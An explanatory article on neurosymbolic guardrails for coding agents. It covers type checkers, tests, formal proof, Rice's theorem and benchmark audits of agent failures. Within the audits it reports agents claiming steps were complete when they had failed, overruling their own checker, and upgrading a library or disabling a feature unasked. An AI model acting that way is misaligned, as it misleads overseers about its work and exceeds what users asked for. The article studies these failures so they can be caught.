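# Neurosymbolic guardrails for code-generating agents: do neural coding agents need symbolic checks to write mostly correct code?

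## What is a symbolic check, and where can it act on a coding agent?

Neurosymbolic guardrails for coding agents are rule-based programs that check the changes a code-writing AI system proposes to software. The neural part is a language model, which proposes code. The symbolic part is ordinary software, such as a compiler or a proof checker, which accepts or rejects the code by applying explicit rules. Programmers have used such checks on their own code for decades. Language models now write much of the world's new software, but no step in their writing process establishes that the program is correct. Whether they need symbolic checks depends on which errors each check can detect and when it runs during the writing.

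### How a model writes a function

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: short words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program is therefore a product, with one factor for each token t:

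P(program | task) = P(t₁ | task) × P(t₂ | task, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | task, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Nothing in the product of token probabilities refers to what the code does when it runs. A model trained on a great deal of working code puts most of its probability on working code, which is why the method succeeds as often as it does. In *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis*, Mukherjee, Wen and colleagues (2021) attributed the elementary errors of that period's models to their treating programs as text. They granted that a model could in principle learn what programs mean from enough text, but thought this difficult in practice for complex languages. Models have improved enormously since then, but they still generate code by sampling tokens.

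Take a small task: return the largest number in a list. One possible draft in the language Python is this.

```
def largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The draft keeps a running maximum, `best`, and starts it at 0 instead of at the first number in the list. On [5, 3, 7] it correctly returns 7, but on [-3, -1] it returns 0, which is not in the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that after `best =` the model gave 90% of its probability to `numbers` (the start of `numbers[0]`, the first element) and 7% to `0`. About seven drafts in a hundred would then start `best` at 0, and the lines that followed would look natural.

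Models do make this mistake. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), which sorted 5,072 bugs from seven models, shows a similar one in a function that should return whichever list has the highest sum. Its running maximum also starts at 0, so if every sum is negative, it returns no list at all. Those models are old now, but *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) includes more recent examples, such as a `clamp` function that forces a number into a range. With a lower bound of 10 and an upper bound of 0, the task's rules call for an error, but the model's code returns 10. All these functions work on ordinary inputs. The `clamp` mistake is more excusable because the model's instructions didn't cover the edge cases, whereas "the largest number in the list" is unambiguous for [-3, -1].

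### The loop around the model

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can read files, write code, run commands and try again. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, passes back their results and enforces any rules.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model samples a response, which is either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the response requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

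Unlike a one-shot generator, a coding agent can receive an error as text and revise its code. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer asks for a web service that reports the ten most visited addresses in a server log. The agent writes the code and some tests, runs them, finds that a malformed log entry breaks the parser, adds input validation and reruns the tests until they pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle in three phases: gather context, take action, verify results.

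In an ordinary session, the model decides when verification is finished. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. The agent may therefore run a strict check, a weak one, or none, unless the harness removes that choice.

### Six checks on one wrong function

A symbolic check is a program that applies explicit rules to code and accepts or rejects it. The main kinds range, very roughly, from weak to strong, depending on how much of a program's intended behaviour they can check. We can apply each kind in turn to the faulty `largest` function.

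A parser checks that the text follows the grammar of the language: brackets close, indentation is consistent. The function passes.

A type checker assigns a type to each expression (a whole number, a piece of text, a list of whole numbers) and confirms that every operation suits the types it receives. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) treats this as the most basic form of static analysis, familiar to every programmer from Java compilers that reject adding a number to a Boolean. The function here passes because it takes a list of whole numbers and returns a whole number, and 0 is a whole number. A function that always returned 42 would pass for the same reason.

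A fuller static analyser, still without running the code, follows values through the program to look for known kinds of error, such as a variable used before it has a value or an index beyond the end of a list. It would find none in this function. An analyser that tracked numeric ranges could even derive that the result is never below zero, which is exactly the bug, but it would have no reason to report this because a function that never returns a negative number can be correct. All the checks so far apply general rules of the language, and the function breaks none of them. It fails to do what was intended, and a machine can check for that only after somebody has written the intention down.

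A test run executes the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. It is a borderline symbolic check because its rules are explicit but cover only those inputs. The test [5, 3, 7] passes, but [-3, -1], with −1 as the expected answer, fails and exposes the bug. Testing catches this bug only if someone thinks to try a list with only negative numbers. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, the test passes and the code stays broken.

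A property-based test checks a general statement about the output instead of specific expected answers, and the computer generates the inputs. Hypothesis, a Python library for this, generates 100 random inputs by default. For `largest` on a non-empty list, two natural properties are that no element exceeds the result and that the result is in the list. The first can't catch this bug, because a maximum that starts at 0 and only rises is never smaller than any element. The second fails whenever all the numbers are negative. If each number is negative half the time, one three-element list in eight triggers the failure, and the chance that 100 such lists all miss it is under two in a million. With ten-element lists, about nine in ten runs of 100 would miss it. Real generators mix lengths, and the short lists are more likely to expose this bug. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input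 that still fails, in this case probably `[-1]`.

It is easy to choose the wrong property. The property-based test for a sorting function in *The Specification Spectrum* checks that each element of the output is no larger than the next, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

Formal proof covers every permitted input. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, the specification consists mainly of preconditions, which the caller must satisfy, and postconditions, which must hold of the result. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file distributed with the language, specifies this task. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postconditions are the two properties above, that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. Only one number can meet both postconditions.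 If two did, each would be in the list and neither could exceed the other, so they would be equal.

The proof goes through the loop invariants, statements that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. One invariant in the file is that the running maximum is in the list, and another is that nothing examined so far exceeds it. Dafny has to establish three things:

1. The invariants hold at the start. The file's version begins with the first element, which is certainly in the list, and it has examined nothing yet.
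2. Each pass preserves them. The running maximum either stays as it was or becomes the element under examination, which is also in the list.
3. At the end they yield the postconditions. Once the loop has examined the whole list, "nothing so far exceeds it" means that nothing exceeds it.

If the starting value is changed to 0, the first step no longer holds, because nothing guarantees that 0 is in the list. Dafny rejects the function without trying any inputs. The postcondition `max in values` rules out the bug, but a hurried author might leave it out because it seems too obvious.

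Code can pass a later check in the order from parser to proof and still fail an earlier one. For example, tests can pass while a line they never reach contains a type error that a type checker would catch. Type checking and proof can also overlap. *The Specification Spectrum* describes refinement types, which attach a logical condition to an ordinary type, such as "a whole number greater than zero". If someone wrote a type that meant "a whole number that occurs in this list", the type checker would be doing a prover's work.

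### Where a check can act

A symbolic check can act earliest while the model is choosing tokens. Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a rule so that, for example, the finished file never contains an unclosed bracket. What the check can block is limited because it runs on an unfinished program. It can't block the line `best = 0` without also blocking many correct functions that begin with it, including one whose next line sets `best` to the first element. *The Specification Spectrum* considers the technique viable for many syntactic problems but calls its performance at scale an open question.

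A check can also inform the model's choices without blocking any of them. Mukherjee and colleagues built a system for Java that ran a static analyser during generation and gave the model facts about the code so far, such as which variables existed at that point and their types. The system produced whole method bodies with fewer basic semantic errors than rival models, some of which were orders of magnitude larger.

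Once a complete draft exists, all six checks are available. The harness, or the model through a tool call, runs the compiler or the tests and appends the error messages to the prompt, and the model revises the draft. From a message such as "expected −1, got 0 on [-3, -1]", the model can learn what went wrong and where to look, which it can't learn from a blocked token. But the message can't force a correct fix, and the model may misread it, fix only the symptom, or declare itself finished.

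The last place a check can act is at a gate, before code is merged into the shared codebase or before a command runs. A repository can refuse any change that fails its tests or its analyser, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. Dafny's introductory guide describes a gate inside the language, which refuses to compile a program until it has proved that every method meets its annotations. Other gates restrict the agent's actions. Codex runs shell commands inside a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network, and it can require the user's approval for a command. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails.

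A guardrail, in the strict sense, is a symbolic check that blocks any code or action that fails it. Token blocking and gates qualify, but error messages fed back to the agent do not, however good the checker that produces them. The same test suite can serve first as feedback and then as the condition for merging. This is often sensible, because a gate alone rejects bad code without helping anyone repair it.

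### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

*Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A sound checker never accepts a program that lacks the property being checked, and a complete checker always accepts a program that has it. If a "positive" is a reported error, a sound checker has a recall of 1 because it reports every real error, and a complete checker has a precision of 1 because every error it reports is real.

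Both words mean nothing until someone names the property. The function `largest` is flawless as grammar and wrong as arithmetic.

| Check | Property | Can it accept a program that lacks the property? | Can it reject a program that has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar | No | No |
| Strict type checker | No operation ever receives a value of the wrong type | No | Yes |
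| Typical bug-finding analyser | The code is free of certain kinds of error | Yes | Yes |
| Tests, property-based or not | The result is right on every input | Yes | No, if the tests themselves are right |
| Dafny proof | The postconditions hold on every permitted input | No | Yes, if the prover cannot find a proof |

Only the parser has "no" in both columns. Better engineering will not bring the other checks up to that standard. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack.

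The running example shows why. Suppose a perfect checker could take any function, always finish, and correctly report whether the function returns the largest number in a list. Take any program P, and build a function that runs P, discards the result, and then finds the largest number by a correct method. This function is correct if P eventually stops, but incorrect if P runs forever, because it then never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Much the same construction works for any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

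The theorem applies only to what programs do, so it doesn't rule out parsers, which check the grammar of the text. It also rules out only a checker that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove a particular program correct, as the Dafny file does for the largest-number function. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes the impossible tool as one that would decide any property of any program, fully automatically and in finite time. Dafny is only partly automatic, because the programmer (or the agent) has to supply annotations such as loop invariants. A type checker is incomplete, because it will reject a function for adding a number to a piece of text even if that line can never run.

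Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list three ways an analysis can fall short: it can run forever, raise false alarms or miss errors. According to the slides, tools that never finish confuse their users, so most tools settle for the other two. Provers commonly impose a time limit and give no answer when they reach it. Bug finders often leave out part of the analysis on purpose. For instance, they might follow a loop for a fixed number of passes and miss whatever happens later. *Software is infrastructure* reports a movement in favour of "soundy" analyses, which are sound apart from exceptions that experts know about and regard as inevitable.

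Whether missed errors or false alarms matter more depends on the job. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) argues that mission-critical software needs a tool that catches every possible error, while an everyday bug finder needs few false alarms, or developers will stop taking its reports seriously. An agent doesn't get bored of false alarms, but each one still adds another round to its loop and may lead it to "repair" correct code. A proof can also fail when the code is correct. According to the Dafny guide, the two main causes of failure are a mismatch between code and specification and a prover that is not clever enough, and telling them apart can be difficult.

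### Mostly correct and guaranteed correct

Disputes about whether agents need symbolic checks often confuse mostly correct code with guaranteed correct code. Code is mostly correct when a high proportion of the programs are right, and a better model can raise that proportion without any checker. A guarantee means that no wrong program can pass, which requires a sound checker.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An agent writes 100 functions, of which 95 are correct. A test suite rejects four of the five wrong ones and none of the correct ones, so 96 functions go through and 99% of them are correct. That is excellent for many purposes, but one wrong function is now in use and nobody knows which. A prover given the same 100 functions rejects all five wrong ones, along with 35 correct ones that it cannot prove correct. The remaining 60 come with a guarantee, but 40 tasks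 have no code.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, put the success rate of leading models at 70–95% on problems in the style of HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming exercises. That figure belongs to the first standard, and it measures functional correctness as experiments usually do, by whether the code passes all the task's tests. They stress that passing a test suite shows only that no tested input triggered a bug, so other inputs still could. They think this gap is crucial for payment processors and medical dose calculators, though it hardly matters for a script that someone will run once and throw away.

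A guarantee covers only the property that was proved. Vempaty and colleagues also use the largest-number task, with a specification that requires only a result of zero or more. A function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets that specification, and Dafny accepts the proof.

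## What do coding agents still get wrong?

A check is worth adding only if agents make the errors it can catch. How often they fail depends heavily on the length of the job. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. One task was to build an interpreter for the language Lua and then update it for four newer versions of the language. A single request can take hours, and each new one starts from the code the agent left behind. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the individual requests but completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of requests after passing the previous one, but only 14.1% after failing it. Some of that gap must come from easy tasks and strong models, but early mistakes clearly harm later work.

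Researchers sort coding agents' failures into kinds by reading the records of failed runs or having another language model read them. The resulting percentages are shares of failures, not of all work, so an error that accounts for a third of the failures in an audit can still be uncommon. The labels are also debatable. In *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), two language models labeled 1,100 failed runs and agreed on only 784. Sometimes the task is at fault. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rejected about a third of the hardest tasks it reviewed because they were broken. In one, the tests required a function name that the instructions never gave.

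### Calls to methods that do not exist

A model can call a plausible-sounding method that doesn't exist. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested models on 189 small problems in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. One model's code used `Int.xor`, which did not exist but was a reasonable guess, because Lean has an equivalent function for natural numbers, `Nat.xor`. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems.

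None of the 2026 audits gives a separate rate for invented methods. The nearest figures come from Shi and colleagues, who had a language model label about 6,000 failed runs by three leading models of early 2026. Depending on the model and harness, 0.6% to 1.4% of the runs had code that would not parse, compile or load, while 15% to 23% had specific, nameable logic bugs. Many of the tasks did not involve coding, so both shares would be higher among coding failures alone, but logic bugs were at least ten times as common in every pairing of model and harness. Python reports a missing method only when the line runs, so some invented methods may have been labeled as logic bugs.

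*BC-Bench* (2026), which uses AL, the language of Microsoft's business software Business Central, also found few such errors, with build failures in 5.7% of failed runs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) is the exception, with 69 of 263 final failures (26.2%) caused by a broken build, a type error or a crash at run time. This category is wider because a program can crash for many reasons, but 65 of the 69 programs met none of the final groups of requirements.

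The elementary errors that Mukherjee and colleagues saw in 2021 models have become rare in most settings, but some still occur in long jobs. They are also the easiest to detect, though this helps only if the agent acts on the report. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 was moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14. Its own type checker flagged 11 methods, but the agent judged them acceptable, and the run failed. A gate would at least have stopped the agent from overruling the checker.

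### Wrong results on unusual inputs

Better models have not made logic errors rare. Many larger programs have errors like the one in the `largest` function, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. In one *Multi-step SWE* run on PDAL, a library for three-dimensional point data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its code returned NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, the boxes that text flows around. Two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

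*BC-Bench* found that the largest group of failures (44.3%) were patches that changed the right region of the code in the wrong way. Manual sorting of these 78 runs showed that the agent had left something unfinished, such as an edge case or a validation step, in 36 and had misused the language or a library in 8. The other 34 contained a wrong condition, calculation or other piece of business logic. Zhao and colleagues, who tested three small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), classified 32.9% of failures as "wrong or incomplete fix".

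Stronger models seem to fail later in the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded the first stage that went wrong in each failed attempt to repair a reported bug. With Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest of the three models compared, more than half of the failures began with the wrong file. The two larger models mostly found the right file and lines but then wrote the wrong change. Such code, like `largest`, usually gets past a parser and an ordinary type checker.

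### Broken assumptions between files

Code in one file often depends on a fact that another file establishes, and an agent can change one side without the other. *Position: Vibe Coding Needs Vibe Reasoning* (Mitchell and Shaaban, 2025) gives an example from an online shop, where one file displays the state of an order and another acts on it. An order can be pending or paid, and a model later adds two states, shipped and cancelled. It adds "cancelled" only to the display, so the customer sees a cancelled order although no code cancels it. It adds "shipped" only to the file that acts on the order's state.

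A type checker can catch both mistakes if the programmer adds a check for unhandled states. In the example, which is written in TypeScript, each file handles the states in a list of cases. The programmer adds a final case that passes any remaining state to a function, `assertNever`, whose input has the type `never`, a type with no values. If the list covers every state, the program compiles. If someone adds a state and forgets a case, the compiler reports a type error in the file that lacks it. Mitchell and Shaaban built a prototype that proposes such checks to the agent Claude Code whenever the code changes, and it flagged and fixed both bugs.

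Measured rates of this kind of error are high, although each study defines it differently. In *TensorBench* (2026), where agents extend a numerical computing framework, between 44.1% and 65.4% of an agent's failed attempts broke a test that had passed before. A broken test shows that the new code disrupted existing behavior, but it does not prove that the fault crossed a file boundary. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* attributes 14.8% of failures to inconsistent shared state. In another 21.7%, the agent's code was not connected to the path a user would take through the program. For example, a finished feature might have no button that leads to it.

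Coding agents do worse on larger changes. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents long proposals to implement in large software systems, and found that they failed most often because they didn't know enough about other modules. For 19 of the agents, finding the relevant code accounted for more failures than any other phase of the work, so stronger models' ability to find the right file for a single bug report does not fully carry over to large changes.

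Some of these assumptions are hard to express as a type. In one of Zeng and colleagues' migration tasks, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Java library Guice from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked, which changed how the application routed two web requests. In a successful run of the same task, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and went back to version 2.0.

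### Dropped and contradictory requirements

Users rarely state all their requirements at once. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) imitates this with a simulated user who reveals requirements over a conversation. GPT-5.5 labelled 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. "Forgotten requirement" made up about a third of the labels, roughly as many as "technical implementation bug". About 14% were for a misreading or bad assumption. Another 12% or so were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agent was mostly not at fault for missing them.

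*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* gives much lower figures. It attributes 4.9% of failures to the agent leaving out a case it had been told about, and another 4.9% to the loss of earlier behaviour. Part of the difference may arise because this study allows only one primary cause per failure. Quoting either number as the rate at which agents forget would be unwise.

Contradictions between requirements are harder to count. Mitchell and Shaaban argue that requirements pile up over a long session until some conflict, and that models tend to obey the latest instruction instead of keeping the code consistent. For example, a shop owner might ask for checkout without an account and, forty messages later, ask that every order belong to a registered customer. An agent can satisfy the second request and disable guest checkout without telling the owner, who may not notice for weeks.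 The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't measure how often this happens.

An agent can also create the conflict itself by writing a test that contradicts the standard. When Qwen 3.8 Max built a mail server for Zeng and colleagues, its workspace contained the official standard for the command that moves messages. The agent reversed the order of the command's arguments to match a test it had written, which violated the standard. The test made the code worse because the agent followed it instead of the standard it was supposed to implement.

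### Loops, timeouts and early stops

Some runs produce no working code. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, reports that an Amazon audit of more than 6,000 failed runs attributed nearly a third of the failures to endless loops and timeouts. The audit by Shi and colleagues is probably the same one, since it is about the same size and one of its contributors shares the name Han Xu with the Amazon speaker AAIF lists. But its published table can't confirm AAIF's second-hand figure, because it groups timeouts with five other labels that the automated judge applied less reliably. The group as a whole appears in 17% to 24% of runs.

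Of the 1,100 failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, 35.1% ended in a loop without progress or an exhausted budget. The share varied widely by harness, from 3% to 95% across six harnesses with Qwen3-Coder-Next. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes one way the harness can make a difference. In one harness, a command that hung hit a time limit, and the model received an error message, recovered and finished in 11 minutes. A second harness set no limit, so when the same command hung, the model received nothing to respond to. GPT-6 partly made up for the missing limit by setting its own on more than half of its commands.

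The strongest models more often stop too early than get stuck in loops. Only 12% of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it listed specific failures and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most, but when it reported a step as complete without reservations, the step still failed 26% of the time. Unjustified claims of success have persisted as models improve. Loops may well be becoming less common, but the two studies used different tasks, so they cannot confirm this.

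### Evidence that the output is often good enough

These audits start from failures, often on tasks chosen for difficulty, and agents appear to do better on ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work.

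The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if much of this code had been bad. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right.

A revert rate is a much weaker measure of quieter errors. It counts a fault only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of patching it. The `largest` function could run for years without being reverted in a company whose lists always contain a positive number, and it would arguably be good enough there. A change whose fault surfaces after six months is also awkward to undo, because newer code depends on it.

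The number of faults, which is what customers experience, can grow even when the share of faulty changes stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline beyond this one company. Across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level by June 2026. Weaker review should let more faults through and raise the revert rate, so the flat rate is reassuring. But subtle faults may also take longer to find if nobody has read the code closely.

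The company also ran automated checks on test coverage and policy, and by the end AI reviewers examined about 84% of pull requests. The study therefore supports the claim that agents working inside an ordinary software process can deliver mostly correct code. It cannot show how the same agents would have done without the checks.

### The cheapest check for each kind of error

The checks below can detect the errors beside them, but most do so only when someone has supplied the right type, test or property.

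| Kind of error | Cheapest symbolic check that can detect it | What the check leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a method that does not exist | Compiler or type checker | A real method used for the wrong purpose; in flexible languages such as Python, some calls that only running the code can resolve |
| Wrong result on an unusual input | Property-based test | Inputs that the generator rarely produces; properties that nobody stated |
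| Broken assumption between files | Type checker, if a type records the assumption; otherwise the existing tests | Assumptions that no type or test records, such as how an application routes a request |
| Finished code that nothing calls | Static analyser that reports unused code | Code that something calls, but not where the user needs it |
| Dropped requirement | A test for each requirement, rerun after every change | Requirements that nobody turned into a test |
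| Contradictory requirements | Tests of both requirements on the same input, since no program can pass both | Conflicts on inputs that the tests omit; which requirement the user really wants |
| Loop or hang | Time limit on each command and step limit on the run | Wrong code from a run that finishes in time |
| False report of success | Gate that reruns the checks itself | Every error that those checks miss |

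## Why might better models not be enough?

As models have improved, invented methods and syntax errors have become rare in most settings. Logic errors and missed requirements might also become rare, leaving symbolic checks with less to catch. Advocates of the checks doubt this will happen, first because of how models generate code.

### Sampling gives no guarantee

A language model assigns at least a little probability to every token at every step, so training can make a wrong program improbable but not impossible. The software that runs the model can discard the least likely tokens before it draws one, but this doesn't reliably remove the wrong ones. In the `largest` example, the 0 that broke the function had a 7% chance and could easily have been kept.

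*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it answers yes or no to a very hard logic question as quickly as to an easy one. The paper concludes that the model can't be reasoning its way to the answer. But a model can use more computation on harder questions by writing out its reasoning first. The paper argues that this merely changes the question put to the model, though later results make that argument hard to sustain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models had to look up numbers and add them. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Longer reasoning makes a right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the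 model still samples its answer.

Human programmers give no guarantee either. Most of the world's software runs without a proof of correctness, and people who accept that have no obvious reason to refuse code from an agent that makes mistakes no more often than people do. This seems to me a good reply if the aim is mostly correct code, but human programmers do as well as they do partly because compilers, tests and colleagues catch their mistakes. Treating agents like people would mean keeping those checks. It might also mean relying on them more, since human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied while its output doubled.

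### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each is right with probability 0.99, whatever happened before. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now add a check that catches 90% of wrong steps, raises no false alarms and forces a retry. Each attempt has one of these outcomes:

- The step is right and the check accepts it (probability 0.99).
- The step is wrong and the check misses it (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).
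- The step is wrong, the check rejects it (0.009), and the agent tries again with the same odds.

Rejected attempts never enter the finished work, so an accepted step is correct with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999. The probability that a hundred such steps are all correct is 0.90. With retries, the agent needs only about 101 attempts instead of 100.

But a model that made a tenth as many errors would do just as well without the check.

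| Chance that a step is right | All 100 steps right, no check | All 100 steps right, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Better models make the check less valuable on a task of fixed length, but tasks don't stay the same length. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time, its chance of getting a 10,000-step task right is again 37% without the check and 90% with it.

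Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions behind this arithmetic to 2023 slides in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun called models of this kind "doomed". But they conclude from the same arithmetic that small gains in accuracy let models complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of finishing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

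Both readings assume that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Real errors cluster in certain tasks. If half of all tasks had no errors and the steps in the other half were right 98% of the time, the average step would be right 99% of the time, and 57% of tasks would have no errors. Agents also fix some of their mistakes, so one wrong step need not ruin a task.

However, earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns, then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often a model got turn 100 wrong, even if it had over 200 billion parameters. This effect makes recovery harder, though it doesn't lower the 37%, which counts only runs with no errors. It is a reason to catch the first mistake early, at least with models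 that show the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Data from real agents suggest that the simple model is wrong, though this doesn't settle much. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Ord abandoned this model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds for every AI model tested. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete 25% of sixteen-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant, and about 35% with a typical value from Hamilton's curve.

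The revision cuts the length of task that the same agent completes 99% of the time from about seven minutes to 25 seconds. Another curve fits the data slightly better and puts that length about twenty times higher, so Ord calls such estimates deeply uncertain. METR (2026) reported that its updated suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail, so the estimates may be hard to improve soon.

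The assumptions about the check are just as questionable. False alarms matter little here. If the check also rejected 18% of correct steps, the 90% would fall only to 88%, though the agent would need about 123 attempts. Retries are a bigger worry, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement will probably repeat the mistake and get stuck.

Most important, 90% is a generous catch rate for any single check. Logic bugs were at least ten times as common as build failures in Shi and colleagues' audit, so a compiler that caught only build failures would catch at most one error in eleven. At that rate, the formula gives a 40% chance of a flawless task, up from 37% with no check. By this calculation, checks help more when they detect the errors agents make most often, which usually requires somebody to write down what the program should do.

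### Can a model check its own work?

A model might not need a separate checker if it could find its own mistakes, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were right. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When they used the known answers to stop the revision as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some errors but couldn't reliably identify which answers needed fixing. Kambhampati and colleagues reported something similar for graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and went on to a wrong one.

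Those models are several generations old, and newer work has separated two possible causes. A model may lack the knowledge to see the error, or it may have the knowledge but not use it on its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared as the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models could evidently correct more errors than they did. Tsui traced the problem to training data that contained almost no examples of self-correction. However, when the errors were ones that models had made naturally, presenting them as someone else's let the models catch only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch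 most of the rest.

The effect also appears in code review. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked models to rate patches for real software bugs. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. When a model rated its patch in the same response that had produced it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because it overrated broken patches. Giving it more room to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, which suggests that the conversation matters more than the idea of authorship. *Style, Not Self* (2026) supports this. Models that seemed to recognise their own code mostly relied on surface cues, and many just picked the longer solution.

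Opening a new conversation is an easy remedy for this bias, but it can't supply missing knowledge. A different model might supply it, though perhaps less often than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. If that carries over to code, reviewers may become less independent as they improve.

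A separate reviewer is still worth having. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways to add verification to seven coding models, on command-line tasks and on repairs to real software. Unprompted, agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again or finishing. Sending an agent back to recheck its work when it tried to finish changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +6.2 points, and the versions that flatly rejected its first attempt to finish raised costs by about half or more. A separate critic, a cheap model with a fresh context, raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on the command-line tasks and 3.9 to 6.6 on the repairs, and increased costs by at most a quarter.

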